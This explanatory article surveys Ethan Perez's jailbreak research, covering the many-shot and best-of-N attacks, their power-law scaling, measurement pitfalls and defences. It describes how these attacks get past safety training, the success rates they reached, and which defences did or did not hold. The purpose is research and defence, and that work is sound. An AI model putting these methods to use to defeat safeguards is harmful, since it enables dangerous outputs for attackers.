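# Ethan Perez's research on jailbreaking: many-shot and best-of-N attacks

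## Ethan Perez, jailbreaks and why his team studied them

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce output that its safety training or other safeguards are meant to prevent. People usually use jailbreaks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to get answers to requests that the models would otherwise refuse. Companies and academics also look for jailbreaks to find weaknesses before someone exploits them, which is called red-teaming.

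Ethan Perez, a research lead at the AI company Anthropic, co-authored two papers on jailbreaks in 2024. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fills a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes one that makes small random changes to a single request and sends each version until one succeeds. Both papers found that the attack became more effective along a regular curve as the number of examples or attempts grew, so small-scale measurements could predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve.

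### Why safety training leaves room for jailbreaks

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Developers then give it safety training, which is much narrower. They fine-tune the model on examples of good responses (supervised learning) or reward good responses (reinforcement learning) until it refuses harmful requests.

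The most widely repeated explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two failure modes. One is competing objectives. Training pushes a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would conflict with the first two. The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs well enough to answer them but never have learned to refuse them.

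To test the idea, Wei and colleagues built attacks from each principle and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming and 317 more that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The two kinds of attack succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from red-teaming, which past safety work should have covered best. As a control, they reversed the instructions that created a conflict between objectives, and that attack then failed on every request.

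This is good evidence that the two principles help people find jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they fully explain why jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks. Researchers still use both principles, for example in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026).

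Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. Competing objectives come from what the training optimises, which does not change with size, and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, fits that view. It reports that some safeguards have improved through targeted effort and investment rather than greater model capability, but that all of them remain vulnerable.

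### Longer prompts and learning from examples

If mismatched generalisation is right, a new ability is a natural place to look for new jailbreaks. In 2023 the ability that grew fastest was handling long inputs. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper, a typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models could take in a million or more, the length of several long novels.

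A long context window has room for many worked examples, each a question with its answer, called a "shot". Models can pick up a pattern from these examples without any change to their weights, the internal numbers set during training. This is called in-context learning. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that performance improved significantly when they went from a few examples to hundreds or thousands. Many-shot jailbreaking misuses this ordinary and useful ability.

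### How researchers measure an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. A request counts as a success even if only one attempt in a hundred produces one.

The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a simple illustration. Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

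1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%. The increase comes only from trying more often. Real requests differ in difficulty, and some attackers adapt to earlier refusals, so actual curves may not follow this formula.

The choice of grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful, can change the figure even more. Nguyen and colleagues applied several graders to the output of eight attacks on three models. For one attack, a grader that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read one model's 50 final responses to that attack and found that 31 only repeated the request in translation, with neither a refusal nor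 any help.

For these reasons, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing success rates from different studies often does not support the conclusions people draw. The paper likens this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A figure such as "78%" means little unless readers know which requests the researchers used, how many attempts they allowed and who graded the answers.

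### Power laws

A power law has the form y = a·x^(−b). In both jailbreaking papers, x is the attacker's effort, measured as either the number of examples or the number of attempts, and y is the negative logarithm of the probability of success. This means y is large when success is unlikely and falls to zero as success becomes certain.

Take a = 2 and b = 0.5, numbers invented for the purpose.

| Effort x | y = 2·x^(−0.5) | Probability of success, e^(−y) |
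|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 1 | 37% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 78% |

Every fourfold increase in effort halves y. On ordinary axes, the points form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out. They form a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, because each step to the right comes with the same step down. Taking logarithms of both sides of y = a·x^(−b) gives the equation of that line, log y = log a − b·log x.

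The intercept of that line, set by a, is its starting height, which shows how hard the attack is with little effort. The exponent, b, is its steepness, which shows how fast the attack gains from more effort. If b were zero, extra effort would gain the attacker nothing. Suppose a defender doubles a from 2 to 4. The attacker can still reach any given success probability, but needs four times the effort, so 78% takes 256 instead of 64. If the defender instead halves b to 0.25, the same result takes an effort of 4,096, and the gap between the two defences widens as the attacker aims for a higher success probability.

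A straight line is also easy to extend, so developers can use it to estimate a risk that they lack the resources to test directly. The estimate holds only if the line stays straight beyond the last measurement.

### Perez's route to the subject

Perez earned a doctorate in natural language processing at New York University and spent time at organisations including DeepMind, Facebook AI Research and Google, according to FAR.AI's profile, *Ethan Perez*. He has been interested in AI safety since he was an undergraduate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he came across that organisation's careers advice while studying computer science, then read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found its argument about the long-term effects of AI compelling.

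His best-known early work in this area automated the search for harmful behaviour. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for a second, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies to half a million questions, a rate of 3.7%. When the team used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the rate passed 40%. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", so the search had concentrated on one weak spot.

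In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez recalled that the project began while he was interning at DeepMind and looking for hard questions with unknown answers. He wanted to use them to test ways of overseeing models that know more than their overseers. He was searching existing data when a colleague suggested having a language model write the questions. The results were so good that he changed the project within the week, and finding a model's vulnerabilities turned out to be an obvious use for the method. This line of work has continued, and *GPT-Red* (2026), on automated red-teaming at scale, cites the 2022 paper.

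By late 2022 Perez was at Anthropic, where he co-authored a large study of manual red teaming, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected and released 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. This result about size is more hopeful than the one Wei and colleagues reached a year later, though the 2022 study did not test the attacks Wei and colleagues later designed.

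In early 2024 Perez's team at Anthropic was working on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave. His page at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, is titled *Ethan Perez* and describes him as leading a team on AI control (keeping a model safe even if it works against its developers), adversarial robustness and other areas. In his own profile, also titled *Ethan Perez*, he gives his title as "research lead" and lists the constitutional classifiers, a later defence against jailbreaks, among his past work.

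### Why jailbreaks, and why then

Perez gave his reasons in the same interview, which he published on 10 April 2024, eight days after Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking. The interviewers were Henry Sleight, then a fellow working under Perez on robustness, and Mikita Balesni of the safety organisation Apollo Research.

Perez said that a few years earlier, few alignment researchers worked on language models and almost any quick experiment could teach something. But by 2024, some safety problems needed solving before developers scaled their models further. He linked this to responsible scaling plans, in which companies commit to having certain safeguards before they move on to more capable systems. Researchers therefore had to work on problems in the order they would arise, and robustness came early. Without it, he said, "bad things will actually happen in the world". He expected jailbreaks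 to cause serious harm "pretty soon" and thought the work was also relevant to longer-term risks.

This was a forecast without a date or probability. Anthropic made a similar but more cautious argument. It said that the models of the day did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks but future ones might, so the time to work on jailbreaks was before those models arrived.

Perez distinguished two ways of picking a project. A researcher working top-down starts from a problem that needs solving and looks for an approach. A researcher working bottom-up notices that a technique gives interesting results, pursues it, and works out along the way what it is good for. His robustness research mixed the two. His team started from a problem, but they didn't know which method would solve it. They could train the model itself to resist attacks, place a monitor around it, or use its internal workings, and Perez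 said they had no clear argument from first principles for any one of these. They tried things, and when an approach gave promising results, they looked for reasons to commit to it. He treated an experiment that takes more than a day as a warning sign, and a month of preparation before the first result as a worse one.

He also urged collaborators to experiment whenever models gain a new capability, since nobody has explored it yet. Both jailbreaking papers fit this advice, many-shot with long context windows and best-of-N with image and audio inputs. This connection is an inference, because Perez discusses neither paper in the interview. His comments there better explain why his team worked on robustness than why it chose these two attacks.

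One reader commented under the transcript that following whatever is quick, and whatever other people are talking about, leads to mediocre projects that someone else would have done anyway. Perez replied that his approach was controversial among alignment researchers, and that it makes sense only for those who think that promising agendas already exist and mainly lack people to carry them out. The objection partly applies to many-shot jailbreaking, since Anthropic wrote that others had already studied short versions of the attack and would probably soon discover the long one independently. But it matters who finds a security flaw first, because a developer that finds one early can warn its competitors. The objection also applies mainly to the bottom-up half of the method, and Perez's case for working on robustness at all was top-down.

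### Who did what

Both papers were team efforts, and Perez led neither project. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* has 34 authors. Cem Anil conceived, developed and led the project, ran the core experiments and worked out the scaling laws. Perez, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud are listed last, as equal advisers. In the contributions statement, Anil and colleagues call Perez "critical in launching this project". They credit him with helping to get the first positive results and the first replication on other companies' models, and with giving guidance on directions and experiments. Grosse and Duvenaud oversaw the project. Grosse also set out its main scientific arguments, and Duvenaud helped develop an explanation of the power laws.

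*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* has ten authors, and John Hughes, Sara Price and Aengus Lynch led the work. None of the three listed Anthropic as an affiliation, though the company supplied funding and computing credits. Hughes wrote the initial proposal and led the forecasting, Price built much of the infrastructure for images and audio, and Lynch led the experiments on text and on combining attacks. According to Hughes and colleagues, Perez advised the first half of the project and commented on the paper. Mrinank Sharma, listed as an equal adviser, was the main supervisor for the second half and wrote a significant share of the paper. Sharma had also worked on defences for the many-shot paper. He later headed Anthropic's safeguards research team and has since resigned, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*.

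## Many-shot jailbreaking: how examples in the prompt overcome refusals

A many-shot jailbreak is a single long prompt. The attacker invents a conversation in which an AI assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the question they want answered. A safety-trained model will usually refuse if the prompt contains only a few of these exchanges, but after a few hundred it tends to answer as the invented assistant does.

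Hundreds of full-length answers can take up tens of thousands of tokens, so the attack only became practical when context windows grew in 2023. The basic attack also needed API access, because chat apps such as ChatGPT didn't let users insert invented turns into a conversation.

### What the tests found

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They used three kinds of test: requests for help with harmful activities, yes-or-no questions that show whether a model has taken on a malevolent personality, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model answers with insults. They report that the attack failed completely on the harmful requests with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The success rates for four categories of request show that "consistently" is a loose description.

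| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The team tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rates did not level off. Insults were much easier to get, and about 8 examples were enough to push the success rate above 50%. The examples did not have to match the topic of the final question as long as they were varied, so the model seems to learn a general tendency to comply.

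Claude 2.0 itself graded the answers, sorting them into refusals and potentially harmful replies. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases, so it detected refusals well, but its labels did not measure whether an answer would have helped anyone do harm.

The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, using only the personality questions. Around 128 examples were enough to make all five models give psychopathic answers almost every time, so the weakness isn't limited to one company's training. But picking the worse of two short answers is a much smaller failure than writing dangerous instructions, so this test is weak evidence about how easily the other companies' models would do that.

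A separate part of the team repeated the attack with their own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences, and used GPT-4 as the grader. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in HarmBench's published results for that model. This is a useful check against coding errors and a lucky choice of questions, though it came from the same team. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments exactly because the data and models are private. The published results also have no error bars.

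### The formula

Success rates are a poor way to study rare events. If a model refuses 250 times out of 250, its true failure rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers written in advance. The averages followed this law:

−E[log P(harmful response)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt, P is the probability of the harmful answer after those examples, and E is the average over many test questions. C sets the intercept and α is the exponent, like a and b in the earlier power-law example. K is an added floor that remains however long the prompt gets. If K is above zero, the straight line on logarithmic axes flattens as it nears that floor.

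P is the probability of one exact wording, so the formula does not directly give a success rate. P is close to the success rate for a yes-or-no question. For a long answer, any exact wording is very improbable, so the left side can be above 100 even when the attack usually works. The curve is more useful for showing how quickly added examples make refusal less likely, including at prompt lengths where the model still refuses every time.

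### Why the examples work

Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack was ordinary in-context learning applied to a bad pattern. To test this, they gave Claude 2.0's base model, before fine-tuning, increasing numbers of examples from six harmless question-answering tasks, including trivia and common-sense reasoning. Its performance followed the same kind of power law as the attack's success. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because different processes can produce the same curve.

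Model size provides a second piece of evidence. Larger models are often better at learning from examples, so if many-shot jailbreaking works through this kind of learning, they should also be easier to jailbreak this way. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models did tend to need fewer examples, and their exponents were larger. This pattern may not hold for all models, since an older family fitted a different formula on two harmless benchmarks, in which size changed the floor but not the exponent.

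The team also worked out a simplified mathematical model of how a power law could arise, in which one component of the network averages information from all the examples. An average over n random examples gets closer to its long-run value as n grows, and the remaining gap in expected success shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of exactly 1. The measured exponents varied with model size, so this mechanism can't be the whole explanation. The team left testing it to future work.

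If the attack does depend on in-context learning, it is awkward to fix, because a crude fix could damage an ability users rely on whenever they show a model a few examples of the format or style they want.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer a more intuitive account. A model behaves as if it starts with expectations about what kind of text it is reading, called a prior, and updates them with each example. If, for example, the odds against a compliant assistant start at a million to one and each example doubles the odds in favour, the odds are about even after 20 examples. If safety training raises the starting odds against compliance to a trillion to one, the attacker needs 40 examples.

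They fitted this Bayesian formula and three others, including the power law, to results from seven open models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were nearly the same, from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They don't claim to have shown that language models really are Bayesian learners. The choice of formula still affects how far developers can trust a forecast. In tests on small models trained on artificial data, the team fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

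Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the prompt matters more than the number or content of the examples. If so, in-context learning would only partly explain why many-shot jailbreaking works.

### Why the exponent matters

A defence can change any of the three numbers in the formula. To see what each is worth, set K to zero and suppose that the attack works once the left side falls to some value t. The attacker needs

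n = (C/t)^(1/α)

examples. Doubling C multiplies this number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5 and 16 if α is 0.25. An attack that used to take 100 examples would then take 400 or 1,600.

That may be plenty for a model with a short context window. But the longest windows of April 2024 were 250 times the typical size of early 2023, enough to cancel out a 16-fold increase in C if α is 0.5, or a fourfold increase if α is 0.25. Attackers can also lower C by combining many-shot jailbreaking with other methods, including best-of-N.

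Lowering the exponent α does much more, because halving it squares the number of examples needed, so 100 becomes 10,000. Raising the floor, K, works at every prompt length. With a K of 5, the typical probability of a harmful one-word answer would stay below 0.7%, since e^(−5) is about 0.0067. Anil and colleagues concluded that a lasting fix has to reduce the exponent or raise K.

### The defences Anthropic tried

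They first measured the curve at several points during ordinary safety training, covering both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. They used the insult test for both stages and added requests involving deception for reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so the model became less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples. The exponent did not fall, and K did not change much. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more extreme without changing what it prefers to say, but the team found that this explained only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

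They then trained models against the attack. For supervised learning, they built prompts with up to 10 examples, mixing harmless and harmful questions and answers in every combination, and ended each prompt with a harmless reply. They tested the trained model on prompts with up to 30 examples. For reinforcement learning, they trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0, replacing the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 examples and giving harmful replies a low reward. Both methods raised the intercept but left the exponent almost unchanged. In the blog post announcing the attack, Anil and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

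Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better in one of the two versions the team tried on 256 harmful questions. The first version put 20 fixed examples of Claude refusing harmful requests before the user's prompt, which cut the success rate of a 205-example attack only from 61% to 54%. The team thought it impractical to keep adding refusals to match each attack. The second version put short text before and after the prompt, warning the model that it might be facing a trick. This cut the success rate to 2%, and the rate stayed low at every attack length the team tested.

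Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affected the model's usefulness. A model warned about tricks might also refuse harmless requests, and refusing too much is an easy way to get a low attack success rate. They said they were still studying this trade-off, including for the newer Claude 3 models.

### Can training lower the exponent after all?

Other developers soon reported more success with training. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes fine-tuning its models on examples of safe behaviour that follow demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. It reports "effectively neutralizing" even attacks with 256 examples, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. Meta used internal tests that outsiders can't reproduce, and it reported how often the model gave unsafe answers, but not how the curve changed. The published comparison covers only the largest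 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Researchers later jailbroke the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with far fewer examples.

Arora and colleagues compared two versions of that smaller model, one that had only been pretrained and one that Meta had also trained to be an assistant. Meta's training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the assistant version still came to favour it. This agrees with Anthropic's result, and it came from outside researchers using a different method on another company's model. But their experiments on small artificial models suggest that the type of training matters. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make one answer more likely than another, also weakened what the model had learned about the unwanted patterns, but it damaged the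 wanted pattern as well.

The most direct challenge comes from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). Nina Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The pair first confirmed that the attack followed a power law on Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks ending in a proper reply, ordinary conversations and some harmless tasks that the model had to learn from examples. They combined this with input sanitisation, which strips users' text of the special markers that identify the speaker. Attackers can make up new speaker labels in response, so half of the attacks in the training data used invented ones.

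Fine-tuning flattened the curve, including on two sets of harmful questions from outside the training data. On the insult test, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. When the prompt held 48 examples, two AI judges rated only 3% and 4% of the original model's replies on that test as appropriate, compared with 97% and 100% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before and did just as well on a new task that it could learn only from examples. The main drawback was in style, as the judges preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations.

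Ackerman and Panickssery say that their findings run counter to the 2024 result, and they attribute the difference to the invented speaker labels. Without the labels, they write, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may matter just as much. Anthropic trained on prompts with up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so it was testing whether the training carried over to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 examples and tested on up to 48, so a flat curve in their test is a weaker result than one on prompts longer than those used in training.

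Their own projections also support this. On one set of harmful questions the curve still sloped downwards, and they estimated that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treated this as too long for the model because they took its context window to be 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 128,000.

Anthropic's finding therefore holds for the training methods it tried, but not for training in general. Anil and colleagues had already written that a different kind of fine-tuning might do better. Nobody has yet shown that a flattened curve stays flat in a large model across hundreds of examples.

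A more recent defence requires no training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, add one fixed example of a refusal after the user's question. Against HarmBench attacks with 32 examples, this cut the success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate stayed low as they increased the number of examples to 256.

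The refusal's effect depended mostly on its position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when Chen and colleagues put the refusal at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when they put the same refusal in the middle. This helps explain why Anthropic's 20 refusals did so little, since they came before the attack, while one of its two warnings came after. Chen and colleagues compare the attack to temporary fine-tuning. In their account, each harmful example pushes the model's internal representation of the question further from the region associated with refusal, and a refusal at the end pushes it back. Their mathematics relies on an approximation, and a simpler explanation is that models give more weight to the text that comes last.

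They also measured whether the models became less capable or refused more harmless questions, which Anthropic had left open. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on seven tests of general ability and long-text reading fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Its refusal rate on a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate on a second set of harmless questions rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

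Chen and colleagues give 63.5% both as Llama's undefended rate with 32 examples and as its peak with 64, so the exact figures call for some caution. They also tested only attacks that predated the defence, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attack designed to defeat it. Because they measured success rates and never retrained the model, they didn't establish whether training can lower the exponent.

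Their results without defenses suggest that the attack had become much less effective against larger models from 2024 and 2025, though it still worked on some requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to about 10% of requests. The rates for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still rose as the prompts got longer, reaching 12.1% and 10.7% with 256 examples.

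## Best-of-N jailbreaking: what repeated attempts achieve, and why

In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker makes small random changes to a harmful request and sends it to the model, and a second model grades the answer. The attacker repeats this with new changes to the original request until an attempt succeeds or N attempts have failed. The attempts are independent, so they can run in parallel. The method doesn't require a long prompt, an invented conversation or access to the model's weights.

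Best-of-N jailbreaking changes the spelling and capitalization of text requests. In images, it changes how the written request and its background look, and in audio, it changes the sound of the voice and the background noise. A person can usually still understand the request.

### What the tests found

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench and made up to 10,000 attempts at each in text, or 7,200 in images and audio. GPT-4o graded the answers. A grader that makes occasional mistakes will eventually pass a useless answer if it grades thousands, so the researchers also read every answer GPT-4o flagged.

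With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of 2024. When the team sent each request to Sonnet once, unaltered, one of the 159 succeeded (0.6%). With 100 altered attempts per request, the success rate on Sonnet was 41%, more than half the rate with 10,000.

After 7,200 attempts on GPT-4o, the attack's success rate was 56% with images and 87% with text. Spoken requests sometimes worked better than written ones. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, their success rate was 59%, about 10 percentage points higher.

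In the 2025 NeurIPS version of the paper, John Hughes and colleagues added that the attack was similarly effective against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Hughes, the lead author, reported in a forum reply that the attack's success rate against the smaller o1-mini was 69.2% after 3,000 attempts. The rate was nearer 90% after as many attempts against GPT-4o mini, which lacks the reasoning training, so the training seems to have helped a little.

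Some of the choices Hughes and colleagues made favour the attacker. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if it was incomplete, although they describe most of the successes as comprehensive. They also turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same.

The success curves come from simulated runs, because repeating the whole attack many times would have cost too much. The team shuffled the recorded attempts at each request 100 times and averaged the results. Each recorded run ended at its first success, so shuffling could move a success on attempt 6,000 earlier but not later. The early part of a curve therefore probably makes the attack look faster than it would be in practice. The success rates at the full number of attempts are not affected.

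### Why altered requests get through

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model usually refuses may get an answer if someone sends it often enough. To test whether this randomness alone explained the results, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered request 500 times. The success rate rose much more slowly than it did with altered requests. They also repeated the attack with the models' randomness set to its minimum. For text requests, this lowered the success rate by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Most of the variation that helped the attack succeed therefore came from the changes to the requests.

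Yet the successful versions had nothing obvious in common. The team found no significant link between the kind of change and the subject of the request, and models shown lists of successful and failed prompts could not describe a difference. Successful prompts usually failed when the team sent them again, getting a harmful answer on average about 30% of the time in text, 25% in images and 15% in audio. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the attack exploits randomness rather than uncovering reliable weak spots.

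That may go slightly too far, since 30% is still much better than the odds of a typical first attempt. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studied the question in small open models, whose internal states researchers can inspect. A simple readout of the model's internal state, taken after it had read an altered prompt but before it had written anything, explained 69% of the variation in how well different versions of a request worked. Some versions do work better than others, but an attacker who sees only the answers can't identify them in advance.

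The number of attempts needed also depends on the request, and a request that is hard to get past one model tends to be hard to get past others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The variation in difficulty between requests explains the shape of the success curve.

### The success curve

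Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N attempts roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b).

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough for a rough fit. At 100 attempts, −log(0.41) is about 0.89, and at 10,000 attempts, −log(0.78) is about 0.25. A hundredfold increase in attempts divided the left side by about 3.6, so

b = log(3.6)/log(100) ≈ 0.28 and a = 0.89 × 100^0.28 ≈ 3.2.

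This line implies a success rate of about 63% after 1,000 attempts. Reaching 95% would take about 3 million attempts, far beyond the last measurement.

In the team's own fits, which used the whole curve, b was similar for many of the models, while a varied considerably. The models therefore differed mainly in how hard they were to jailbreak at the start, and less in how quickly the attack's success rose with more attempts.

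Hughes and colleagues tested whether the curve could forecast success rates by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the rate at the end of the run. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, with the largest error for images (6.3 points) and the smallest for audio (2.5). Where the final success rate was high, the forecasts were consistently too low, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the attack.

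This law looks like the one for many-shot jailbreaking, but it describes the share of requests that have succeeded at least once, while the many-shot law describes the probability of one particular harmful answer. The exponents of the two laws therefore can't be compared, and the two curves have different explanations.

### Where the power law comes from

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the best-of-N power law is puzzling. Several of them had worked on the original paper, and they reused its data. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. When they plotted the requests one by one, each did follow an exponential, and the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

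Averaging slows the curve, for example in an invented test set where half of the requests have a p of 0.1 and the other half a p of 0.0001.

| Attempts | Success on easy half | Success on hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

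The attack succeeds on the easy half of the requests within 100 attempts. The average success rate then barely rises until there are enough attempts to start succeeding on the hard half. This gives a curve with two steps, but a real test set has requests of every difficulty, so the steps merge into a smooth, slow climb.

The power law requires a particular distribution of difficulty across requests. After N attempts, the requests that remain unbroken are roughly those whose chance of success per attempt is below 1/N. If the share of requests with a chance below p shrinks in proportion to p^b as p approaches zero, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to N^(−b). When that share is small, it is almost equal to −log(ASR), which gives the formula that Hughes and colleagues found. With b at 0.28, about half of the requests with a chance below one in 1,000 would also have a chance below one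 in 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this distribution near zero is sufficient for the power law and, under mild assumptions, necessary.

The one model that broke the pattern supports the explanation. The success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request to that model had succeeded at least once within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down. (Hughes and colleagues give 94% for a Llama model of this size, but after human review, which may account for the difference.)

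The value of b therefore depends on both the model and the set of test requests. Adding many very hard requests would flatten the curve for the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that people who build test sets help create the pattern by aiming for a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a curve if it is a clean power law.

### Does the power law hold?

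Three groups took up this explanation in 2026 and disagreed about what happens to the curve at large N.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that the success chances follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the failure rate approaches a power law as attempts increase. They used the distribution to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, for three kinds of attack on two models, with two graders. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of success, when the true chance might be one in 500.

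Feng and colleagues also reran the text version of best-of-N on newer models. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 89% or 93% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini and 88% or 98% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the grader. On GPT-4.1 mini, it was at first less successful than an attack that uses a specially trained model to write its prompts, but it had overtaken that attack by the 15th attempt, so a comparison based on single attempts would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

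Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that the power law sometimes gives way to an exponential. They sampled many answers to harmful requests, with and without extra text that a program had optimised to weaken refusals. Without this text the success rate grew slowly, as a power law. With it, the failure rate on weaker models took the form

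C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk),

where k is the number of samples. The last factor takes over when k is large. In their account, μ is above zero when even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of an unsafe answer, which rules out the near-impossible requests that a power law depends on. A stronger model from OpenAI stayed on the power law under the same kind of attack. These experiments add fixed text to a request and don't alter it afresh each time, so they bear on best-of-N only indirectly.

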